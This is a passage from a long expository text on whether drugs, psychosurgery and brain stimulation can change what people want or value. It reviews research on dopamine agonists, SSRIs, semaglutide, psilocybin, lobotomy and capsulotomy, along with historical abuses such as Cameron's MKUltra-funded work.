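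Sullins is right that the order of events matters. But looking only at people's present condition would miss harm they had recovered from, and no survey includes people who killed themselves.

Lefevor and colleagues followed the same people from 2022 to 2024. In 2022, those who were trying to change their sexual orientation or had recently stopped scored 9.7 on a 27-point depression scale, against 6.9 for the others. By 2024, when most of them had stopped trying, the scores were 7.8 and 5.9. The groups did not differ in suicidality in either year, and a combined test of four health measures found no significant difference in 2024. The remaining gap in depression is modest, and nobody had measured these people's mood before they first tried to change, so earlier depression could account for some of it.

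The American Psychological Association found that people who believed they should have been able to change, but could not, described the failure itself as a major cause of distress and of a poor opinion of themselves.

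## Can drugs change what people want?

Conversion therapists tried to change people's sexual desires with prayer, conversation or electric shocks, and usually failed. Drugs can act more directly on the parts of the brain that make people want things. The best evidence that they can change what someone wants came by accident, when doctors treating the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease with drugs found that some of their patients had taken up gambling.

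### New urges in Parkinson's patients

Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and in learning from rewards. Many patients take levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which imitate it. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* (Clark and Dagher, 2014) dates the first report of pathological gambling among these patients to 2000. Doctors also noticed compulsive buying, binge eating and compulsive sexual behaviour, and they call all four "impulse control disorders".

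The reports were surprising because clinicians generally describe people with Parkinson's as industrious, punctual and cautious. Before they fall ill, they are also less likely than others to smoke or drink. A few have behaved very strangely on dopamine drugs. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists a man of 50 who got seven tattoos in six months and was planning five more, and two people aged 70 and 71 who felt an urge to sing the same song again and again.

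The usual explanation starts from an influential theory of what dopamine does. On this theory, dopamine cells signal how far a reward differs from what the brain expected, and the brain uses the difference to learn:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

Here *V* is how good the brain expects an action to be, *r* is how good it turns out to be, and *α* is the speed of learning. If the result is better than expected, dopamine cells fire a burst and the action becomes more attractive. If it is worse, they pause and the action becomes less attractive. An agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the pause, so a patient may learn normally from wins but poorly from losses. Consistent with this, Clark and Dagher report that Parkinson's patients learn better from good outcomes on their medication and better from bad outcomes off it.

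Suppose that a £1 bet wins £8 one time in ten and otherwise loses the pound. It loses 10p on average, and someone who learns equally from wins and losses will come to value it at about minus 10p. If losses have only half their normal effect on learning, *V* settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

$$0.1 \times (8 - V) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 \times (V + 1), \qquad V \approx 0.64$$

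This gambler's brain treats a losing bet as if it were worth 64p. The numbers are invented, and Clark and Dagher call their model hypothetical and incomplete. But the example illustrates how a drug could make someone want to gamble without changing his opinions about money.

*Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* (Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues, 2014) explains why a treatment for movement can affect the brain's response to rewards. Early in the disease, the brain's movement circuits have lost much of their dopamine while its reward circuits are fairly intact. A dose that restores movement can therefore overstimulate the reward circuits. Dopamine agonists may be especially likely to do this because they bind strongly to D3, a type of dopamine receptor found in areas involved in motivation.

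### How many patients develop them

Published estimates of how many patients on dopamine drugs have impulse control disorders range from 3.5% to 43%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients at a single point in time, according to an MDedge conference report. Of the patients taking dopamine agonists, 17% had at least one of these disorders, compared with 7% of the other patients. Compulsive buying was the most common (7.2% vs. 2.9%) and gambling the least common (3.5% vs. 1.6%).

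*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients, whom specialists interviewed every year for up to five years. Among the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The estimate was 52% for patients who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had, though the second group was so small that its true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

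Fewer patients had a disorder at any one time: 20% at the start and 33% after five years. Someone who gambled compulsively in the second year and stopped in the third counts towards the 46% but not the 33%. This is one reason estimates vary so much.

Estimates also differ because researchers ask in different ways. In Shanghai, Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients*, interviewed 217 patients and had a specialist confirm each suspected case, which left nine people, or about 4%. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, reached about 45% by also counting milder behaviours, obsessive hobbies and overuse of the medication itself. Patients also conceal these problems or fail to notice them, so a short interview will probably miss some. Drug habits and culture differ between countries too. Gatto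 and Aldinio (2019), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease. A Brief and Comprehensive Review*, note that in Weintraub's study, living in the United States appeared to be a risk factor in its own right.

Neither Weintraub nor Corvol assigned the drugs at random. Doctors prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway, so age could explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Corvol and colleagues found that the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment. Before starting agonists, patients are about as impulsive as similar healthy people. Doctors have also seen the same urges in people who don't have the brain damage that Parkinson's causes and take agonists for other conditions, such as restless legs syndrome and fibromyalgia.

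Roughly half of the agonist users in Corvol's study had no such trouble in five years. The risk is higher for people who were already impulsive or fond of novelty, or who had a personal or family history of addiction. So in many cases the drug probably strengthened an existing tendency, even if the person had never acted on it.

### What happens when the dose comes down

Mamikonyan, Siderowf and colleagues telephoned 15 patients an average of 29 months after first studying them (*Long-Term Follow-Up of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease*, 2008). Twelve had stopped taking their dopamine agonist or greatly reduced the dose. All twelve said their urges had weakened or gone, and ten no longer met the criteria for an impulse control disorder. The group as a whole was taking more levodopa instead, and their movement had not got worse.

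This study was small and relied on patients' reports, and urges sometimes fade without any change of treatment. One case listed by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing than a single case usually is. A 63-year-old man developed an urge to smoke while taking pramipexole, lost it when he stopped the drug, and developed it again when his doctors switched him to ropinirole.

The longer-term results look less encouraging. Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues (2024), in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 78 patients with these disorders and found that 54% still had one after an average of 4.4 years. But doctors had decided to stop the agonist in only 19% of them, and to cut the dose by more than half in 13%, so at least two thirds had no large reduction. Stopping can be hard because some patients suffer a disabling withdrawal syndrome, and many don't want to give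 up a drug that lets them move.

It is doubtful that any of these patients acquired a new value. Many hide the behaviour because they feel ashamed or guilty, and a man who is ashamed of his gambling still disapproves of it. He has a new want that his old values oppose. Other patients seem untroubled while their families are frantic, and the drug may have changed more than an urge in them. The passion for art that a few patients develop may be the closest thing to a new value. A patient who would be sorry to lose his new love of painting is in a very different position from one who has gambled away his pension. Gatto and Aldinio report that researchers disagree about whether to call this passion a disorder, since it may be an innate skill that the treatment brings out.

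### Restoring motivation on purpose

Psychiatrists have recently started using this effect deliberately. Some depressed people lose interest in nearly everything they used to enjoy, and ordinary antidepressants often do little to help. Lund University's *Parkinson's medication shows promise in treating treatment-resistant depression* describes a 2026 trial in which 82 such patients added pramipexole or a placebo to their existing medication. Over nine weeks, the pramipexole group recovered more of their pleasure and motivation. Motion sensor data also linked the drug to more everyday physical activity, which is harder to attribute to hopeful answers on a questionnaire.

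A larger British trial measured depression in general. *Pramipexole augmentation for the acute phase of treatment-resistant, unipolar depression* (2025) reports that depression scores among 150 patients started at about 16 and, after 12 weeks, had fallen by 6.4 points on pramipexole and 2.4 on placebo. One patient in five stopped taking pramipexole because of side effects, compared with one in twenty on placebo. The Medicine Maker mentions only two cases of impulse control disorder, but patients took the drug for less than a year, and in Parkinson's the risk rises with time.

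If a depressed woman who used to love gardening starts gardening again on pramipexole, the drug has made it easier for her to want things rather than taught her to value gardens. Her own history has determined which things she wants. In the Parkinson's patients, the same drug produced desires that many of them would rather not have had, such as the urge to gamble, and doctors who prescribe it cannot choose which desires it produces.

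### Antidepressants and personality

The most common antidepressants, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), act on another chemical, serotonin. In *Personality change during depression treatment*, Tang and colleagues (2009) tested whether the SSRI paroxetine also changes personality. They randomly assigned 240 depressed adults to paroxetine (120), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60).

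Their trial helps with a problem in the psychotherapy studies, where better personality scores might have meant only that people were less depressed. In the placebo group, depression improved by 1.2 standard deviations, but neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and extraversion hardly moved. So people can recover a good deal without their personality scores changing much. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. Those ratios are so large partly because they divide by the placebo group's very small changes, but the difference was still much too large to be due to chance. Cognitive therapy also reduced neuroticism more than the placebo did, but relief of depression could explain that difference.

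*Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* supports the result, since paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did after the researchers allowed for changes in patients' other psychological symptoms. By contrast, *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, a trial of a related drug in healthy relatives of depressed people, found no major direct effect on neuroticism. But these volunteers had low or middling neuroticism to begin with, and an SSRI may calm only people who worry a great deal.

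Even if the paroxetine result is entirely right, it concerns a disposition that most patients were happy to lose. A less anxious man may go to more parties and quarrel less with his wife, but the trial gives no evidence that he will come to care about different things. SSRIs are also not very selective about which feelings they affect. They commonly reduce sexual desire, and some people who take them say that all their emotions have become duller.

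### Weakening one appetite

Drugs can also reduce a specific want that someone has chosen to target. Doctors prescribe GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone, for diabetes and obesity. According to *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, researchers began testing them against alcohol problems because patients unexpectedly reported losing interest in drinking.

In the first randomised trial, 127 people who wanted treatment for alcohol use disorder took exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* notes that only 58 finished. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* reports that exenatide did not significantly reduce the number of heavy drinking days, though the brain's reward areas responded less to reminders of alcohol. Patients with obesity did drink less on the drug,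 but this result comes from an exploratory analysis. When researchers compare several groups, one will often show a benefit by chance.

Semaglutide has done better. In a trial published in 2025, people on a low dose drank less when researchers offered them alcohol in a laboratory. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that in daily life they had weaker cravings and fewer drinks on the days they drank. But they drank on just as many days, and their average consumption per calendar day did not fall significantly. Later trials have also found fewer heavy drinking days, but the results still vary between measures.

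A person who still opens a bottle on Friday but leaves half of it has a weaker appetite for alcohol, and may have the same opinion of it as before. Appetite for food shrinks too. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, the treated group lost 5% of their body weight, while the placebo group's weight hardly changed. The treated group's depression scores did not change, which is some reassurance that the drug had not simply made life less enjoyable. Researchers don't yet know how much of the effect on drinking comes from changes in reward, weight loss, or feeling slightly sick.

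Doctors have been lowering testosterone for much longer in men who have committed sexual offences or fear that they will. In the best trial, conducted in Sweden, Landgren and colleagues (2020) recruited 52 men with paedophilic disorder who had sought help. Each man received an injection of either a placebo or degarelix, a drug that rapidly stops the body making testosterone. Two weeks later, the treated men scored lower on a combined measure of risk. They were less preoccupied with sex and had weaker paedophilic symptoms, but their empathy and self-control had not detectably improved. Two of the treated men went into hospital with increased suicidal thoughts.

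Testosterone supports sexual desire of every kind, so lowering it weakens a man's attraction to both adults and children. There is no good evidence that it redirects desire from children to adults. For a man who is afraid of what he might do, a weaker desire may be enough, but testosterone normally returns when treatment ends, so the benefit lasts only as long as he continues it. The trial also doesn't show how many offences the drug prevents. A Cochrane review in 2015 found only seven small trials of drugs for people who had sexually offended or might do so, all of them more than twenty years old.

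### Drugs for trust and morality

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that modern weapons let a few malicious people do so much harm that humanity urgently needs to improve its moral character, with drugs if necessary. At the time, one drug seemed like it might work.

Three years earlier, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had given men a nasal spray of either oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, or a placebo. The men then played a game in which they could give money to a stranger. Any money they gave would grow, but the stranger could keep it all. On oxytocin, 13 of 29 men gave the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 on placebo. Newspapers began to call oxytocin the "trust hormone".

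The gap between the groups was 24 percentage points. With so few men, its margin of error was

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{29} + \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{29}} \approx 0.23$$

or 23 points either way. The result had barely passed the usual test of significance, and the true effect could have been close to nothing. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a replication with 677 participants and a plan that they had registered in advance. Ernst Fehr, who had worked on the original experiment, was on the team. They found no overall effect of oxytocin on trust. They did see a hint of one among less trusting people who had had no contact with their partners, but that was an exploratory finding of the kind that had caused the trouble in the first place.

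In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a single dose of the SSRI citalopram, which acts on serotonin, and presented them with dilemmas such as whether to push a man to his death to save five others. The drug made people less willing to do the harm. It also made them less likely to punish a stranger who had offered them an unfair share of some money. In a later experiment, volunteers could give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or another person would receive. On a placebo they gave up about 44p per shock to spare the other person, and on citalopram about 73p. But on citalopram they also gave up more to spare themselves, around 60p instead of 35p.

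So citalopram may make harm in general more unpleasant to think about, which is different from making people kinder. It is also unclear whether the first experiment made anyone more moral, since that depends on whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and people disagree about that. A person who lets unfairness go unpunished may be forgiving or merely passive. These experiments were smaller than the oxytocin replication, and they measured the effects of one dose on one afternoon. Millions of people take SSRIs every day, and if the drugs greatly improved moral character, the people close to them would probably have noticed.

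### Psychedelics and beliefs

Psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active ingredient in "magic mushrooms", are a more plausible way of changing what people care about, since many users rank the experience among the most meaningful of their lives. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that healthy volunteers who had a mystical experience on psilocybin became more open to new ideas and experiences, and that many remained more open than before when tested over a year later. The finding drew attention because openness tends to decline slowly in adults.

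Later studies have given mixed results. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* reports that openness and extraversion rose and neuroticism fell within three months in patients whose depression had resisted other treatment. But the study had no control group, and people recovering from a long depression are likely to become more outgoing and curious anyway. Several studies of healthy volunteers have not found the rise in openness. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* compared psilocybin with a six-week course of an ordinary antidepressant. Both groups became less neurotic, less disagreeable and less impulsive, and a formal comparison found no difference in the size of the changes. If an ordinary antidepressant changes personality about as much as psilocybin does, the mystical experience may not be the main cause.

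Reports that psychedelics change beliefs have a similar history. In 2018 two British researchers found that patients held less authoritarian political views after taking psilocybin, but they had treated only seven people. In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people before and after psychedelic retreats and found that they had moved away from the belief that only physical things exist. Some of the shift remained six months later. But people who pay for such a retreat may already be moving in that direction, and they spend the week with others who share such ideas. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues followed people who had chosen to take psilocybin and found that they became more inclined to believe that other things have minds, but no more likely to switch between atheism and religious belief.

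Fair tests are also very hard to run, because almost everyone can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic or a placebo. Volunteers usually hope for a transformation, and their guides often do too. As with the waiting lists in the personality studies, this hope may account for some of the result. Some researchers also think psychedelics make people more suggestible. If so, the drug may only make it easier for people to adopt new beliefs, and their surroundings may determine which ones.

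### Cameron and the CIA

In the 1950s the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron took that idea much further, without his patients' informed consent. He ran the Allan Memorial Institute in Montreal and had been president of the American Psychiatric Association. He believed that mental illness consisted of bad patterns of thought and behaviour, and that a doctor could wipe them out and put healthy ones in their place. He called the first stage "depatterning" and used heavy doses of drugs and electric shocks. The second stage, "psychic driving", relied on messages repeated over and over.

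The CIA began paying for some of this work through a front organisation in 1957. The money came from MKUltra, a secret programme the agency had started in 1953 to look for ways to control people's minds. Cameron's patients did not know the CIA was involved. Many had come to him with ordinary complaints such as anxiety or depression after childbirth.

He succeeded at the first stage in the sense that patients lost their memories. Some forgot their families or had to relearn how to use the toilet. The second stage failed. After Cameron left in 1964, his successor ended the treatment, and two of the institute's researchers traced the patients. Of those who responded, 60% still had memory gaps covering six months to ten years before the treatment. Cameron's patients had done no better than patients who had received more ordinary care. In 1992 the Canadian government began paying 77 of Cameron's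 former patients 100,000 Canadian dollars each in compensation.

As far as anyone can tell, MKUltra had no more success elsewhere. CIA officers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of them, an army scientist named Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window in 1953, nine days after being drugged. By its own account, the agency still knew of no effective truth serum or "recruitment pill" in 1960. The record is incomplete because the CIA's director ordered the files destroyed in 1973, so a secret success can't be ruled out. But the agency had good reason to keep using a method that worked, and it wound the programme down in the 1960s.

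Cameron's failure is informative because he had so many advantages. Like the officials at the Peking prison, he controlled nearly everything his patients saw and heard, and he could also damage their brains. The officials at least got confessions and a handful of lasting converts. They worked on a prisoner's existing principles, whereas Cameron was trying to destroy whatever was already in his patients' minds. A person who can't remember her own children has very little for a new value to fit in with.

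### Strength and content

The five tests give a fairly consistent picture of the treatments that changed anything:

| | Large? | Specific? | Lasting? | General across situations? | Free of damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine agonists | In some patients, very | No, several urges may appear | Mostly fades after stopping | Yes, it affects daily life | No, some patients lose savings and marriages |
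| Paroxetine | Moderately | Partly | Unclear after stopping | Patients say so | Sexual side effects are common |
| Semaglutide | Modestly | No, it also reduces eating | Unknown for alcohol | In the laboratory and at home | Mostly |
| Lowering testosterone | Yes | No, it weakens all sexual desire | Only during treatment | Probably | No |
| Psilocybin | Modestly | Unclear | For months in some studies | Mostly by self-report | Usually, in careful trials |
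| Cameron's treatment | Yes, as destruction | No | The damage lasted | Yes | No |

The most common failure when drugs are used to change what people want is that they affect more than the intended want. A doctor can choose the substance and the dose, but the drug acts on every receptor it fits, and dopamine and serotonin receptors are involved in hundreds of different wants. A value such as honesty or loyalty to the working class depends on what the person understands by honesty or class, and there is no receptor for either value.

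Dopamine agonists strengthen wanting in these Parkinson's patients, but what a patient ends up wanting depends largely on their sex, history and surroundings. Men are more likely to develop compulsive sexual behaviour, and women to develop binge eating or compulsive buying. Where patients live also seems to affect which compulsion they develop.

The distinction between how strongly people want things and what they want may matter less than this suggests. A cautious accountant who becomes a gambler has changed in a way that matters to everyone around him, whatever we call it. A change in strength can also lead to a change in content over time. If a drug makes a man sociable for ten years, he will make different friends, and their opinions may become his, though nobody would have chosen which values he ended up with. The trials have been far too short to detect this, so it could be happening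 to many people who take antidepressants for decades.

Drugs seem to be most useful when a person's wants already conflict. An alcoholic who wants to be a good father needs a weaker desire to drink, not a new value, and semaglutide may weaken that desire. If he had never cared about his children, the drug would make him drink a little less but wouldn't make him care about them.

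## Can brain surgery or electrical stimulation change values?

Drugs act on every part of the brain that has the right receptors, but a surgeon can cut, burn or put an electrode in one small area. If particular values depend on particular areas, surgery should be able to change them more selectively than drugs can.

### What lobotomy cut

Egas Moniz, a Portuguese neurologist, believed that in mental illness a few dominant ideas crowd out everything else, and that they persist because the connections between certain brain cells have become fixed. He concluded that a surgeon could cure the patient by destroying those connections. He chose the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, partly because he thought they were very important to mental life and partly because surgeons had already operated there without much apparent harm. Robin calls these foundations shaky in *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*.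 Moniz himself soon declared that the treatment rested on its results and not on theory.

Moniz and the surgeon Almeida Lima began in November 1935. They injected alcohol through small holes in the skull to destroy white matter, the nerve fibres that connect brain areas. According to *The Legacy of Egas Moniz*, they then switched to an instrument called a leucotome, which cut six cores in the white matter on each side. The cuts partly disconnected the frontal lobes from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and from areas involved in emotion. British doctors called the operation leucotomy and Americans called it lobotomy. Surgeons often couldn't see what they were cutting, so they didn't know exactly which fibres they cut, let alone which ideas those fibres were involved in.

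Moniz reported that seven of his first 20 patients were cured and another seven improved, but he had followed them for only one to three months. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* quotes him describing the operation in 1937 as "always safe". When a few patients seemed apathetic, he suggested that they might always have been apathetic, since nobody had known them very well before the operation. Robin mentions a similarly optimistic British report from 1943, which said that no patient had got worse, even though two of the 50 had died.

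In the United States, the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts made larger cuts and popularised the operation. They advised limiting it to severe cases that nothing else had helped, according to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, but doctors soon used it indiscriminately, partly to relieve overcrowded asylums. Freeman then adopted a faster version, pushing an instrument like an ice pick through the eye socket. In West Virginia in 1952, 228 patients had this operation in twelve days. *From lobotomy to connectomics* (González, Rumià and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of operations in this period at up to 60,000. *Family influence and psychiatric care* counts over 10,000 patients in England and Wales alone between 1942 and 1954.

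*Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, Freeman's own follow-up of 3,000 patients, reports that five to ten years after the original kind of lobotomy, about 70% of patients with schizophrenia, 80% of those with mood disorders and 90% of those with neuroses were living outside hospital. But private patients did twice as well as patients from state hospitals. Both groups had the same operation, so much of the success probably depended on who the patients were and their circumstances at home.

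### What the follow-ups found

Some patients would have left hospital without an operation. Robin cites a 1939 review of nearly 4,000 cases of schizophrenia in which 26% had been discharged. Hare's *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (1952) reported that about 30% of patients in Bristol, most of whom had schizophrenia, were out of hospital a year after the operation. The 26% makes that result much less striking, though the comparison isn't exact because Hare's patients had seemed hopeless beforehand. Hare thought the operation was valuable on the whole, and doubted that anyone could still test it against a control group.

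In West Virginia, Freeman compared lobotomised patients with patients whose relatives had refused permission for the operation. After a year, 85 of the 228 lobotomised patients were out of hospital, against 5 of the 202 others. Robin found that the hospitals had sent lobotomised patients home within two weeks where possible, after giving them lectures on how to recover, and had urged their families to be patient with them. Of the 135 who went home early, 50 were back within the year. Nobody had made the same effort for the others, whose families may also have been less keen to have them home.

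Robin's own study made a fairer comparison. At Runwell Hospital in Essex, he matched 198 leucotomised patients with 198 others of the same sex who had entered hospital at a similar age and stayed for a similar time. Over the following years, the leucotomised patients were no more likely to leave than the others, left no sooner, and spent as much time in hospital altogether. Those with schizophrenia left more often, but they also came back more often. In a more closely matched group of 60 pairs, 18% of the leucotomised patients developed epilepsy.

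Robin did not assign the operation at random, and doctors may have chosen patients who were getting worse. To check this, he compared records of the 60 pairs' behaviour in their first three months in hospital. The two groups were similar in nearly everything, except that the leucotomised patients had expressed more delusions. A reviewer in The Spectator (1959) praised the study but pointed out that it covered only inpatients. People with severe obsessions who had managed to stay at home might have done better.

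Discharge from hospital is weak evidence of what patients cared about. Doctors who looked at personality mostly described losses. A 1946 report from Robin's hospital listed selfishness, laziness, tactlessness, bad language, less affection and less initiative. Another psychiatrist, Maurice Partridge, found more inertia, blunted feeling, simpler thinking and more attention to the immediate. A doctor quoted in *Family influence and psychiatric care* thought that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". Patients were unreliable judges of these changes. A Swedish researcher reported that when he asked patients whether they had changed for the worse, they always said no.

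These descriptions came from doctors who knew which patients had had the operation. Robin had ward nurses rate the long-stay patients without telling them the purpose of the research, and the nurses saw no difference in mood, activity or aggressiveness between patients who had had the operation and those who hadn't. But a rating scale for a back ward is crude, and many of the unoperated patients were probably withdrawn already. The loss of initiative was also reported in too many places to be the prejudice of a few observers.

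Moniz had hoped to destroy fixed ideas. According to *Results of Leucotomy*, a review of Partridge's work, cutting these fibres should reduce the fullness of emotional experience but not get rid of delusions. So a woman who believed that her neighbours were poisoning her might still believe it but be less upset by it, and she might also care less about her children. Lobotomy could make patients care less about almost everything, but there is no sign that it ever replaced an old value with a new one.

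### Smaller cuts for obsessions

Antipsychotic drugs largely replaced lobotomy from the 1950s. A few centres still make much smaller cuts, mostly for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that no other treatment has helped. People with OCD have frightening intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking, often for most of the day. They usually know this is unreasonable.

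In cingulotomy, the surgeon destroys part of the cingulum, a bundle of fibres linking the frontal lobes to areas involved in emotion. In capsulotomy, the target is a different bundle, which runs between the frontal lobes, the thalamus and the striatum, an area involved in habits and rewards. Doctors measure the results on the Yale-Brown scale, which runs from 0 to 40, and usually say that a patient has responded if the score falls by at least 35%. A patient who starts at 32 would have to reach about 21, which still means a good deal of OCD. Lauro, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, review the main studies:

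| Operation | Patients | Responded | Effects on personality and thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cingulotomy, 1989–2009 | 64 | 47% | Less spontaneous behaviour, in separate research |
| Capsulotomy with heated electrodes, 1988–2000 | 25 | 48% | Apathy and poorer planning in half |
| Capsulotomy with focused radiation, aimed lower | 55 | 56% | Apathy in one patient |

These patients had been ill for many years, so it is unlikely that half of them would have recovered this much by themselves. But only one randomised trial has compared a real operation with a sham one, and it had 16 patients. More patients responded to the real operation, which used radiation, than to the sham.

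Capsulotomy shows most clearly how benefit and harm depend on the size and position of the cut. *Radiofrequency Lesioning for Movement and Psychiatric Disorders* describes a surgical team's first capsulotomy, a large one. The patient's OCD disappeared completely, but he became apathetic. The team then moved its target, as other surgeons have, and the newer operations seem to cause far less apathy. However, one study cited in *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* found permanent or serious harm in 21.4% of capsulotomy patients. Cingulotomy seems less harmful. *Surgical treatment of obsessive compulsive disorders*, a 2009 review, found no reports of a lasting and significant decline in behaviour or thinking after it.

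Even a completely successful operation would not change the patient's values. A man who washes his hands for six hours a day typically wishes he didn't, and surgery helps him live by the values he already has. Lauro and colleagues think that capsulotomy works by blunting extreme negative emotion, so that he can resist washing without panicking and gradually learn that nothing terrible happens.

The effect of surgery on people who approve of their own rigidity would be more informative. People with an obsessive-compulsive *personality* are perfectionist and controlling, and often think everyone else is careless. *Obsessive–Compulsive Personality Symptoms Predict Poorer Response to Gamma Ventral Capsulotomy* (Copetti, Lopes and colleagues, 2020) found that patients with more of these traits benefited less. Perhaps the operation weakens fear more than it weakens a standard the person believes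 in, but such patients may also just be harder to treat.

### Two attempts on sexual desire

In the 1960s and 1970s, surgeons in West Germany operated on several dozen men to change their sexual desires. Many of the men had committed sexual offences, some against children. Others were homosexual. The surgeons destroyed a small part of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain that helps control hormones, hunger and sexual behaviour. They relied on animal experiments in which similar damage had reduced abnormal sexual activity. They reported that most of the men improved, and claimed that some lost the unwanted desire but could still have ordinary relationships with women.

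There is little reason to believe the stronger claim. The surgeons had no comparison group and largely judged their own results. Many of the men were in custody and could hope for release if the operation succeeded, so, like prisoners who confess, they had a reason to say what the authorities wanted to hear. A general loss of sexual desire would also have looked like success. West German doctors were already castrating some offenders under a law that is still in force, according to *New research issues in the history of German sexology and sexual medicine*. Castration reduces the sex drive, as testosterone-lowering drugs do, and the brain operations may have done only that. The hypothalamic operations ended after heavy criticism in the 1970s.

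Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, used electrodes instead. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment his group published in 1963. They implanted electrodes in eight areas of a 35-year-old man's brain, labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive", and gave him a lever and a button to operate them.

In 1972 Heath and a colleague reported that they had used this kind of stimulation to produce heterosexual behaviour in a 24-year-old homosexual man with epilepsy and depression. The electrodes were in the septal area, where stimulation can feel intensely pleasant. They showed him films of heterosexual sex and let him trigger the stimulation himself, which he did more than a thousand times in one session. Then they hired a prostitute, and he had sex with her in the laboratory. Heath claimed that the man later had a relationship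 with a woman, but the man had also had sex with men again.

This was one patient, and his progress was reported by the doctors who had set out to change him. Stimulation may have made him enjoy sex with a woman on that occasion, but after hours of electrically induced pleasure he might have enjoyed many things. As with the men in the aversion experiments, behaviour in a laboratory was poor evidence of lasting attraction. In 1973 the psychologist Elliot Valenstein examined the claims about brain stimulation in a book. *Neurorights in History* quotes his view that there was only a "very remote possibility" of using brain stimulation to control people.

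### Tumours and strokes

Nobody could ethically repeat these experiments now, but disease and injury sometimes damage the same parts of the brain. Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow reported the most famous case in 2003, and *From Neuroscience to Law* retells it. A 40-year-old man with no known history of sexual interest in children began collecting pornography, including child pornography, and made advances to his young stepdaughter. The day before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache, said he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and propositioned the staff. A scan found a large tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps people restrain impulses.

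After surgeons removed the tumour, he completed a treatment programme and went home. About a year later, the headaches came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and his symptoms eased after surgeons removed it again. The behaviour came and went twice with the tumour, which makes this stronger evidence of cause than most single cases provide.

It is less clear what the tumour changed. We have only his word that he had never been attracted to children before, and he had good reasons to deny any earlier attraction. He was also propositioning adults, had problems with his balance, and seemed unconcerned when he urinated on himself. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* attributes his behaviour to a loss of impulse control. His fear that he might rape his landlady suggests that he still thought rape was wrong.

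Other cases support this interpretation. In *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, Joyal (2023) collected the cases of 64 people, all but one of them men, who began to abuse children or show sexual interest in them after neurological damage. Joyal argues that they fit a general syndrome of impulsivity or excessive sexual behaviour better than a real change in sexual interest. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* lists other symptoms in 19 such patients, including exhibitionism, irritability, compulsive behaviour and poor judgement about money. Doctors write up these cases because they are shocking, so the 64 cases don't show how rarely brain damage has this effect.

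Damage can also remove a desire. Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues studied 129 people who smoked when they suffered brain damage, mostly from strokes (*Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, 2022). About a quarter quit smoking immediately, without difficulty or craving. The damage was in many different places, so the researchers used scans of healthy people to find what each place is normally connected to. The damaged areas in those who lost the craving tended to belong to the same circuit.

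Fear after a stroke can also help people stop smoking, but it would not explain why the damage in these patients shared a pattern of connections. The finding has encouraged doctors who want to treat addiction with electrodes, though results so far vary widely. *Deep brain stimulation for substance use disorder*, a meta-analysis, found that about 93% of the variation in results between studies was due to something other than chance.

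Like the drinkers on semaglutide, these smokers may have lost a craving without changing their opinion of the habit.

### Turning the current up and down

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) lets doctors influence a chosen area without destroying it. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them under the skin to a pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. The generator typically sends about 130 pulses a second, and a clinician can change their strength, length and frequency. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a newer view of how DBS works, that the current disrupts abnormal rhythms and lets a circuit of brain areas communicate more normally. Doctors at first thought the current only silenced nearby tissue.

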